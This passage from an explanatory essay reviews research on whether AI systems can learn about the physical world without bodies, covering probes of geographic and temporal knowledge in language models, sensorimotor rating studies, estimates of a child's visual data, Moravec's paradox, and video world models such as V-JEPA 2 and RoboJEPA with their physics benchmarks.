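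For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, *R*² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Larger models did better, and more complicated probes barely improved the results.

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract information from the model, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons that tracked place or time. They took one that tracked release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model and forced its activation to different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. The decade that the model predicted changed in each case, so at least some of this information affects what the model writes.

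The probe, rather than the model, may have learned the geography. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and put every place at the centre of its country, which would give a high *R*² even if the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and refitted the probe with whole countries left out. Its error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. They called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geometry.

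Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took the objection much further. He ran the same kind of probe on the same places, but replaced the language model with fixed vectors that record which words tend to appear together. He first represented each place by averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in its name. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes places that share a name. He compared both with Llama-2 and with Pythia, an open model trained on less text.

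| Source of the vectors | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

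Much of the map could therefore be recovered from word associations alone. Barenholtz found that the vectors for names of places farther east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and that the vectors for places farther south are closer to those for words such as "dengue". A high score also requires little more than knowing each place's country. A predictor that gave every place the average coordinates of its country reached an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, predictions from every set of vectors were worse than guessing the average position of that continent's places.

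Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a time direction in embeddings without fitting a probe. They subtracted the embeddings of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, which gives a direction that should correspond to "later", and ranked the remaining texts along it. They report that this recovers a meaningful chronological order for presidential speeches and newspaper articles. But a speech is full of the names and concerns of its year, so Barenholtz's explanation fits this result as well as an internal timeline does.

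Barenholtz claims only that success with a probe cannot establish that language models have an internal model of the world. I think his result strengthens one part of the case that AI can learn from text without physical experience. If averaged word vectors that ignore word order already contain a rough map, text must carry a good deal of geography. But his result considerably weakens the claim that a model turns this information into something one could navigate by. Llama-2 dates from 2023, however, so its errors are weak evidence of how accurately current models can place a town.

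### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

People often write about places, dates and colours, but much less about how things feel in the hand. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 4,442 words to compare models with people on both kinds of knowledge.

The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated separately how much they experience something through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five body parts. "Flower", for example, gets one rating for smell and another for action with the torso.

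The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. When the researchers asked how strongly the models experienced a word through smell, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience it.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

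| Model | Pretraining data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every model did worse on the senses and movement than on the general scales. Surprisingly, though, GPT-4's ratings for touch and for hand and arm action agreed with individual people's ratings slightly more than people's ratings agreed with one another.

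Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images explains part of GPT-4's lead. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely associated with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% when comparing Gemini with PaLM. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of images, because the models in each pair may differ in many other ways and the companies published little about how they trained them. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which counts against their explanation.

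All four models in the table are old. The GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and developers have since replaced these systems several times. The results show a weakness in early chatbots, but they cannot establish the limits of what models can learn from text.

### Knowing an association and volunteering it

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They chose abstract nouns on the theory that people understand even these partly through bodily, emotional and social experience. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations.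 The researchers then checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words.

The language models' answers mostly did not match people's. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with the human ones, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the correlation was 0.33 for the best model and 0.91 between groups of people. In the first experiment, leading models named too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. The models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

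Part of this gap may come from comparing a single model with groups of people. The human figure describes two groups, and averaging over a group cancels out individual differences. Each model answered ten times, but its answers may vary less than those of ten people. A single person asked ten times would presumably also score below 0.97. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop to 0.37, but a fair estimate of the gap would need a single person's score.

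The gap shrank when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models for ratings instead of free answers. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and movement, had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models gave more human-like ratings, but not reliably more human-like free answers. The models had evidently learned many of the associations but did not mention them in free answers as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that more text and larger models probably won't close the gap in free answers. They may be right, but their rating experiment suggests that the gap often arises because the models lack the habit of mentioning an experience. This could have more to do with how developers train chatbots to answer than with whether the chatbots have bodies.

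A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that low scores can reflect how a model uses a scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on people's sensory and movement ratings of words. They then measured how closely the arrangement of words based on the model's ratings matched the arrangement based on human ratings. For English words, this similarity rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words, so the improvement was not tied to particular English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the similarity for movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

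Wu and colleagues describe this as reducing an "embodiment gap", but the model improved dramatically from training on numerical ratings, without having a body. GPT-4o-mini's original ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. This is probably a poor measure of what it knew about how things look, because it can describe photographs. When Wu and colleagues trained it on similar material in the form of questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. This suggests that much of what the model learned from the ratings was how to do the rating task, although the transfer between languages and from the senses to movement suggests that it learned something more general too.

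### People blind from birth

Like language models, people who have never seen colour learn about it largely from language. According to Xu and colleagues, studies have found that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts, and respond to them, much as sighted people do. This suggests that language can teach people a lot about a sense they lack.

This is good evidence against the idea that each concept requires the corresponding sensation. It is weaker evidence that a system can do without sensation altogether, because a blind person still has touch, hearing and a body, and talks with people who are pointing at, handling or describing things nearby. Xu and colleagues note that information from touch and from inside the body correlates with visual knowledge, so a blind person's other senses may fill in some of what is missing, whereas a text-only model has no senses to draw on.

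A blind child learns what colour words mean from far less language than GPT-3 was trained on. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. The child's greater efficiency could come from the other senses, from conversation, or from a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, and this evidence alone cannot separate these causes. The comparison is compatible with the claim that physical experience makes learning more efficient, but it doesn't show that a robot's experience would do the same for a language model.

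### Whether resembling people is a measure of ability

Studies of ratings and free answers measure how closely a model resembles people, not what it can do. Xu's models were in effect predicting survey results. A model could predict perfectly that people associate "jar" with the hands and still be unable to estimate how hard to twist a stuck lid. A model might also answer "justice" with a list of related words, where a person would mention anger, and still judge a contract dispute very well.

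Chlapanis and colleagues found that larger and generally stronger models did not reliably give more human-like free answers. This is a further reason to doubt that such resemblance is necessary for general ability, since it should then have increased as the models became more capable. They conclude that the mismatch is not simply due to a lack of capability. Ratings did improve with model size, but this may be because better models are also better at guessing what a survey would find.

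Resemblance to human answers matters for some jobs. A novelist's assistant or a counselling program that seldom mentions feelings would be worse at its work, and a psychologist who wants to replace human raters with a model needs its answers to match theirs. For most other work, a better test would use questions about the physical world that have right answers, such as whether a given shelf will hold a given load. A model that answers them correctly has learned something useful about shelves, whether or not it associates "shelf" with the same things people do.

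## What physical experience contains that text does not

Language models have learned the order of the months and a rough map of the world from text. Children learn that cups fall and balls roll before they can read. One explanation is that the senses deliver far more data than reading does. This explanation does not depend on a theory of meaning, and the difference in data can be calculated.

### A four-year-old's eyes and a language model's reading

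Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known comparison between the data in text and in a child's visual experience in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). He assumed that a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of words, and that each token takes up two bytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read that much. For the child, he assumed 16,000 waking hours in the first four years and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second.

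Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is about 58 times larger than the model's, though LeCun gave the figure as 50. By these estimates, a child's eyes need only 300 hours, or about a month of waking life, to take in more data than the model's entire training text contains.

The waking hours are reasonable, at 11 a day, and each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres. The least certain number is the 10 bytes a second per fibre, which implies 160 megabits a second for the two eyes together. Other estimates of what the optic nerves send to the brain range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second. At 10 megabits, the child has seen 3.6 times as much data as the text contains, rather than 58 times as much. At 1 megabit, the text contains nearly three times as much data as the child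 has seen.

LeCun's figures for text and vision have also moved much closer together. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that at a conference in Paris in 2026, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and a child's visual input at about the same. The text figure is five times his earlier one. The figure for the child is about a tenth of his earlier one, which is what one would get if each optic nerve fibre carried one byte a second.

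### How much of it is worth having

Even a correct count of bytes would not show how much a child can learn from them. By LeCun's 2024 figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 1.2 billion bytes, as many as about 5,000 novels, but learns almost nothing after the first second. When Lex Fridman interviewed LeCun (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he raised the objection that language, by contrast, is already compressed, because people pick out what matters before they write it down.

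The ratio of useful visual data to useful text data is 58 × *v*/*t*, where *v* is the useful share of the visual bytes and *t* is the useful share of the text bytes. In the table, *v* varies and *t* is fixed at 1, on the assumption that all the text is useful.

| Useful share of visual bytes | Child's data relative to 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Child's data relative to 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
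| 100% | 58 times | 12 times |
| 10% | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 0.58 times | 0.12 times |
| 0.1% | 0.058 times | 0.012 times |

By LeCun's 2024 numbers, a child and a language model receive the same amount of useful data if 1.7% of the visual bytes and all of the text are useful. Text is repetitive too, and if only a quarter of it is useful, the visual share needed to match it falls to about 0.4%.

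LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards this as an advantage, a point Le (2025) also records in *Model Distillation*. A system that learns by prediction needs data in which one part helps to predict another. A perfectly compressed video would look like random noise, leaving nothing to predict. He is right that redundant data can teach something, but the ten-thousandth view of the same wall adds very little to the first few hundred.

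The useful share also depends on what the learner is trying to learn. Watching water move in a bath may help a great deal with learning to pour but not at all with learning tax law, so no single row of the table is correct for intelligence in general.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more damaging objection in a comment on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He estimated from memory that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as intelligent as sighted people, except at things that directly require sight. If LeCun's 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes make up 99% of a child's input, a blind child receives about 1.2 × 10¹³, which is less than the language model's text. The quantity of visual data is therefore unlikely to be what makes people intelligent. However, blind children still have their other senses,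 and data from those may be worth far more per byte than visual data.

LeCun's position also does not require AI to have a body. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. He proposes a system that learns mainly from video by predicting abstract descriptions of what comes next, which relies more on observation than on physical action.

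### Learning quickly from few words

Children learn language from relatively few words. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberate overestimate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, or about 105 million words by the age of four. LeCun's language model trains on 7.5 trillion, about 70,000 times as many. Physical experience is one possible explanation for the difference.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people's earlier experience accounts for much of the difference in how much training people and deep learning systems need. It points out that the 17-year-old in LeCun's often-used example, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, has already had nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. As evidence, it cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no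 longer recognise objects by sight. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes to finish the altered one. Most of the changes had little effect on a trained program that had never relied on knowing what familiar objects look like.

The experiment shows that people learn games quickly because they already know a lot, but much of what they know is also written down. A language model's training text includes the facts that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. Text can substitute for experience as a source of this kind of knowledge, though it may be slower.

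Byrnes replied that experience cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, a developer could produce a competent driver by giving an existing learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving. He thinks somebody would have done this already if it worked, since it would be much easier than what self-driving companies do. He believes the brain also has a better way of learning, which more physical data alone would not supply.

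Researchers have tested part of this directly by training networks on what a child saw and heard. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes the recordings. Three children wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing about 500 hours of video, including 221 hours from a child known as S. About a quarter of S's videos had transcripts of the speech.

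Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of S's recordings, less than 1% of the child's waking hours during the recording period. One network turned each video frame into a vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training moved the vectors for a frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and moved mismatched pairs apart. When the researchers gave the trained model a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It also recognised some objects in pictures unlike anything in the recordings.

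A general learning method can therefore connect common nouns to things in view from a small amount of ordinary experience, without built-in knowledge of language. But picking out a ball is much simpler than understanding a sentence, and the result came from one child. To test whether it held for other children, Vong and Lake (2025) transcribed speech automatically, which gave them seven times as much data. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, they report that networks could learn words from each of the three children's recordings.

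Another limitation is that the 2024 model went over its data repeatedly and out of order, which no child can do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusions about how children learn. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addressed this by training a model on the recordings once, in chronological order, and the model still learned which words went with which objects.

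Caregivers also often mention things that are out of sight, or that the child looks at a moment later. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that groups parts of the image into objects, follows them for a few moments, and then matches them to words. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's model on a test drawn from S's recordings. The gain came from a better assumption about how the world is organised, not from more experience.

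These models learned from perception, the second rung of the ladder, without acting on anything. S had chosen where to point the camera. A model with no robot body can learn from the results of a child's curiosity in this way, but it cannot move the camera to check a guess of its own.

### What a recipe leaves out

Cracking an egg is an example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Recipe writers tell the cook to tap the egg firmly and pull the halves apart. Food scientists have measured the force that breaks a typical shell, so a language model can learn that number too. But the next egg may have a thinner shell. A cook feels the shell give and stops pressing, then pulls just hard enough to tear the membrane without piercing the yolk.

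Better records could supply some of this. Cooks could wear gloves with pressure sensors, and a model could train on the forces they used without touching an egg. As with the jar lid, however, a robot can learn how strong the next shell is only by touching it. The robot must also react within a fraction of a second, which takes practice, though a good enough simulation might provide that practice.

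In a statement included in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientist Joe Paton mentions cracking and separating eggs as something future robots might do. He also asks how a language model could ever understand the word "grasp" without having grasped anything. The egg example is about skill, so it does not help answer his question about meaning.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of automation

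Moravec's paradox, that walking is harder for machines than chess, goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He explained it by evolution, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepted part of this explanation but argued that a skill's age alone does not make it hard for machines. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange data much faster than people do. A skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction for long enough that natural selection could refine it.

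Erdil also pointed out that the genome is too small to store a billion years of detailed experience. It holds about 400 megabytes, while storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution could have specified the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. This makes childhood experience more important than Moravec's account suggests.

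Erdil thought AI systems already used far more data than the brain and similar or greater computing power, so he concluded that the brain's advantage had to come from its algorithms, not from more experience. This contradicts LeCun. Erdil is clearly right about the amount of text, but he is right about sensory data only if most of what the eye sends to the brain is redundant.

He used this account to predict which work AI will take over first. He expected early progress in the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, in software engineering, in novels, music and digital art, and in the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He thought working in person would not in itself protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists need little unusual dexterity. As a rough guide, he suggested looking at how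 far the best people outperform the typical person after the same training. If the gap is wide, evolution has probably done little to perfect the skill, so AI should reach it sooner.

The mathematics medals that Bengio and colleagues reported fit this forecast, but the history of computer vision fits it less well. Vision evolved long ago and is vital to survival, yet by Erdil's account software could outline objects in photographs as well as people could by the 2010s, before chatbots were fluent. He can explain this by the large supply of training images, because under his theory abundant data can also make up for a worse algorithm. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since any surprising success can be attributed to data.

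The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) doubts that the paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argued that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, while predicting hit songs and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both. AI researchers find such tasks uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining examples suggest that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He also warned that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision around 2012.

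His criticism is effective against the slogan that hard things are easy for AI. It is less effective against Erdil's argument, because Erdil gives a reason why particular skills should be difficult and does not need the pattern to hold across all tasks.

Moravec also thought that human reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Arvind Narayanan similarly suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without this foundation. If they are right about machines as well as people, a lack of physical experience would eventually limit AI's abstract work too. The order in which AI masters tasks cannot establish that they are right.

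### The argument from evolution and childhood

Fellous and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, note that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is on a continuum with our own, which suggests that human intelligence grew out of controlling a body. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence.

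A shared origin does not show that embodiment is necessary. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells and needs food, but few people conclude that an intelligent machine must eat. Similarly, everything that could stay aloft under its own control had wings until the first balloons showed that wings were unnecessary. Blake Richards, another contributor, compares brains and AI to birds and aeroplanes, which deal with the same aerodynamics in different ways. Showing that a body is necessary requires identifying something that only a body can provide.

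Fellous and colleagues propose that physical experience provides feedback that text lacks. In their account, an agent that explores, changes its surroundings and experiences the results gets meaningful rewards and learns how its environment works. They define an embodied system as "physical, biological, or simulated", so a character in a sufficiently rich virtual world would qualify. Their hypothesis therefore requires the third rung of the ladder, but not a robot.

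They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This distinction, like the reply that performance is not understanding, means that no test score could confirm or refute the hypothesis. Christopher Kanan, also a contributor, avoids this problem by separating two goals. He expects systems without human-like minds to do much economically valuable work through software, and thinks only human-like AI will need some form of embodiment.

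Infants who act on objects choose what to test, so they can concentrate on whatever they are unsure about, whereas someone watching a video has to wait for the right event to happen. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another to the floor and watch each one fall. By ten months, they have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them.

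This is good evidence that acting makes learning more efficient, but it does not show that watching could never be enough. LeCun himself mentions astronomy, where people learned to predict how the planets move without being able to touch them.

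## Learning from video by predicting what happens next

An AI system might learn about cups and doors by watching video, without handling them, as astronomers learned about the planets. Video is plentiful and, like text, needs no human labels, because the model's predictions can be checked against what comes next in the recording. A model predicting what happens after a cup slides off a table will be more accurate if its internal states reflect gravity and the fact that objects still exist when hidden.

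Video records movement but not force or touch. It also shows only what people chose to do. If everyone in the clips carries full mugs slowly, a model can learn that full mugs move slowly without learning that coffee spills when the carrier runs, which a robot needs to know when choosing how fast to walk.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that a world model must represent hidden states of the environment and how they change with the agent's actions. Animals learn such models by acting, and their brains distinguish the changes the animals cause from those that would have happened anyway. By this definition, a program that only continues videos is not yet a world model, even if its videos look good.

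### Predicting the picture

Video generators predict the picture itself. Many use a method called flow matching, including those that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, studied. A program first compresses a clip into an array of numbers, *z*₀, from which a decoder can restore the frames. It then mixes the array with random noise ε of the same size:

*z*<sub>σ</sub> = (1 − σ) *z*₀ + σε

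The network receives this mixture, the noise level σ and some context, such as the opening frame. It learns to output ε − *z*₀, the direction from the clip towards the noise. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and takes steps in the opposite direction.

The noise matters because the future is often uncertain. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, the single guess with the smallest squared error puts it in the middle, where it never goes. A generator can produce either outcome by starting from different noise. But it still has to draw every leaf somewhere, even if we only need to predict whether a ball will hit the tree.

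### Predicting a description instead

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a list of numbers describing the missing part of a scene, and it can leave out details that nobody could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, applied the method to more than a million hours of internet video. The paper gives the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of each blade.

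Training works as follows:

1. A program divides a clip *y* into small blocks and removes some of them, leaving *x*.
2. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns *x* into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor *P*, receives those vectors and markers Δ for the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the vectors that belong there.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct vectors.

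The training algorithm minimises the difference:

‖*P*(Δ, *E*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)) − sg(*E*<sub>θ̄</sub>(*y*))‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the missing blocks only. θ stands for the encoder's weights and θ̄ for the copy's.

If a JEPA's encoder outputs zeros for every clip, its predictor can output zeros too, and the penalty falls to zero although neither has learned anything. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen because a JEPA produces its own targets. A pixel predictor can't collapse this way because its targets are real pictures.

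The remedy has two parts. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the training algorithm treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the encoder and predictor on the other side. The copy's weights then follow the encoder's through a moving average,

θ̄ ← *m*θ̄ + (1 − *m*)θ,

where *m* is slightly below 1. The algorithm therefore cannot reduce the penalty by pulling the targets directly towards the predictions. Outputting zeros would still earn a perfect score, so the remedy makes collapse unlikely without ruling it out.

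Leaving out detail is also risky. A hairline crack is a tiny part of a picture of a glass, but it matters to a robot about to pick the glass up. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a planner built on these descriptions is limited by the information in them.

Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million video clips raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only 1 percentage point, while enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5. V-JEPA 2 compared more favorably with earlier systems at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system.

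### Choosing an action by predicting its result

At this stage the model could not predict the effect of an action, because its training data did not specify which actions people took. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered remotely, including failed attempts. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opened. The predictor learned to output the description of the next frame from the recent frames, the arm's state and the action.

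To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a description *z*<sub>g</sub>. A program then proposes many action sequences at random and scores each one by how far from the goal the predictor expects it to end:

distance = ‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>; *s*, *z*) − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖₁

Here *s* is the arm's current state and *z* describes the current camera image. Suppose each description had only two numbers and the goal's description were (3, 1). If three candidate sequences would end at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3), their distances from the goal would be 2, 1 and 3, so the second is best. The program keeps the best candidates, proposes new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the effect of a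 bad prediction.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a controller trained to copy demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to the same robot recordings. The table gives success rates over ten trials in one of the laboratories.

| System | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Pick up and place a cup | Pick up and place a box |
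|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 with actions | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, even when planning only one action ahead. Cosmos took four minutes with a tenth as many candidate actions. This is good evidence that planning is faster when a model predicts descriptions instead of pixels. It is weaker evidence that models learn less physics from predicting pixels, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and its developers had not built it for this use. V-JEPA 2 also had help from the researchers, who gave it two intermediate photographs as well as the final one for the pick-and-place tasks and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

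These results support LeCun's view that a system can learn to act "largely by observation", in the paper's words. The encoder was trained on over 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. But the robot data were essential because they were the only part of the training that linked actions to their effects.

### Larger models and more robot data

The successor system used far more of that data. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) assembled 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. Several cameras filmed some of the action, so the video covers 6,692 hours of action, more than 100 times what V-JEPA 2 had. They kept an updated encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, frozen and trained action predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

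They then looked for a formula relating prediction error to *C*, the number of calculations used in training. The best of the four they tried was

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* *C*<sup>α − γ ln *C*</sup>.

*E* is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power went into training. Setting γ to zero gives an ordinary power law. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then extended it to models with 4 and 8 billion. Its predictions were off by 0.0006 on real-robot recordings and 0.0014 on simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law.

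The researchers chose this formula because it best predicted the two largest models, so its accuracy on those models is not a completely independent test. A still larger model would provide a cleaner one.

Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are already close to the lowest error this data allows, and that further progress will probably need more varied interaction data. But their estimate of that limit, *E*, depends heavily on the formula. For the simulated kitchens, the chosen curve gives 0.171, while the ordinary power law gives 0.075. The limit also fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, so it depends on the training method as well as the data.

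In simulation, easier abilities appeared before harder ones as training computation grew. Learning to move the gripper to a position took about 10²⁰ calculations, and learning to do so while holding an object took three times as many. Reaching around an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹ calculations, and pushing an object towards a target at about 10²².

On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Both pick-and-place rates are lower than V-JEPA 2's, but RoboJEPA received only a photograph of the final state and had to work out the intermediate steps. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

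### Laws or remembered cases

A video model can produce a convincing video of a falling ball by following the law of gravity or by copying similar videos. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested models on simple two-dimensional motion and reported that the models imitated training examples.

Motamed and colleagues introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes, from three angles. A model sees the start of an experiment and must generate the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated motion matches the real motion in place, timing and amount. A second take of each experiment shows how much the real result varies. The researchers concluded that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation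 alone, but that significant challenges remain.

Comparing a generated video with real footage is an imperfect test of physics. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. One description specified only a stationary rubber duck on a table, and the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched the duck, which the description hadn't ruled out. After the researchers corrected the benchmark, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models, and another model fell from fourth to last.

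*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators without reference films by measuring relationships that must hold within each video. For example, a ball thrown at 45° rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers before returning to its starting height, whatever its speed, so a program can check the ratio in pixels. Of eight generators tested on 40 tasks, Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.76 out of 100.

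| Task | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Water settles at the same level in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Light reflects from a mirror | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| An object falls freely | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Two equal masses collide | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Ice containing a stone melts in water | 15.0 | 0.0 |

A video can earn up to 15 points for keeping its objects continuous and identifiable, and the rest depends on physical measurements. No model therefore earned any points for physics on the ice task. The connected vessels may be easier because a single still picture can show equal water levels, whereas in free fall the object must have fallen the right distance at each moment. The scores are only a rough guide to how physically realistic a video looks to people. The program ranked pairs of videos the same way as a human judge 51.6% of the time, though two human judges agreed with each other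 only 56.6% of the time.

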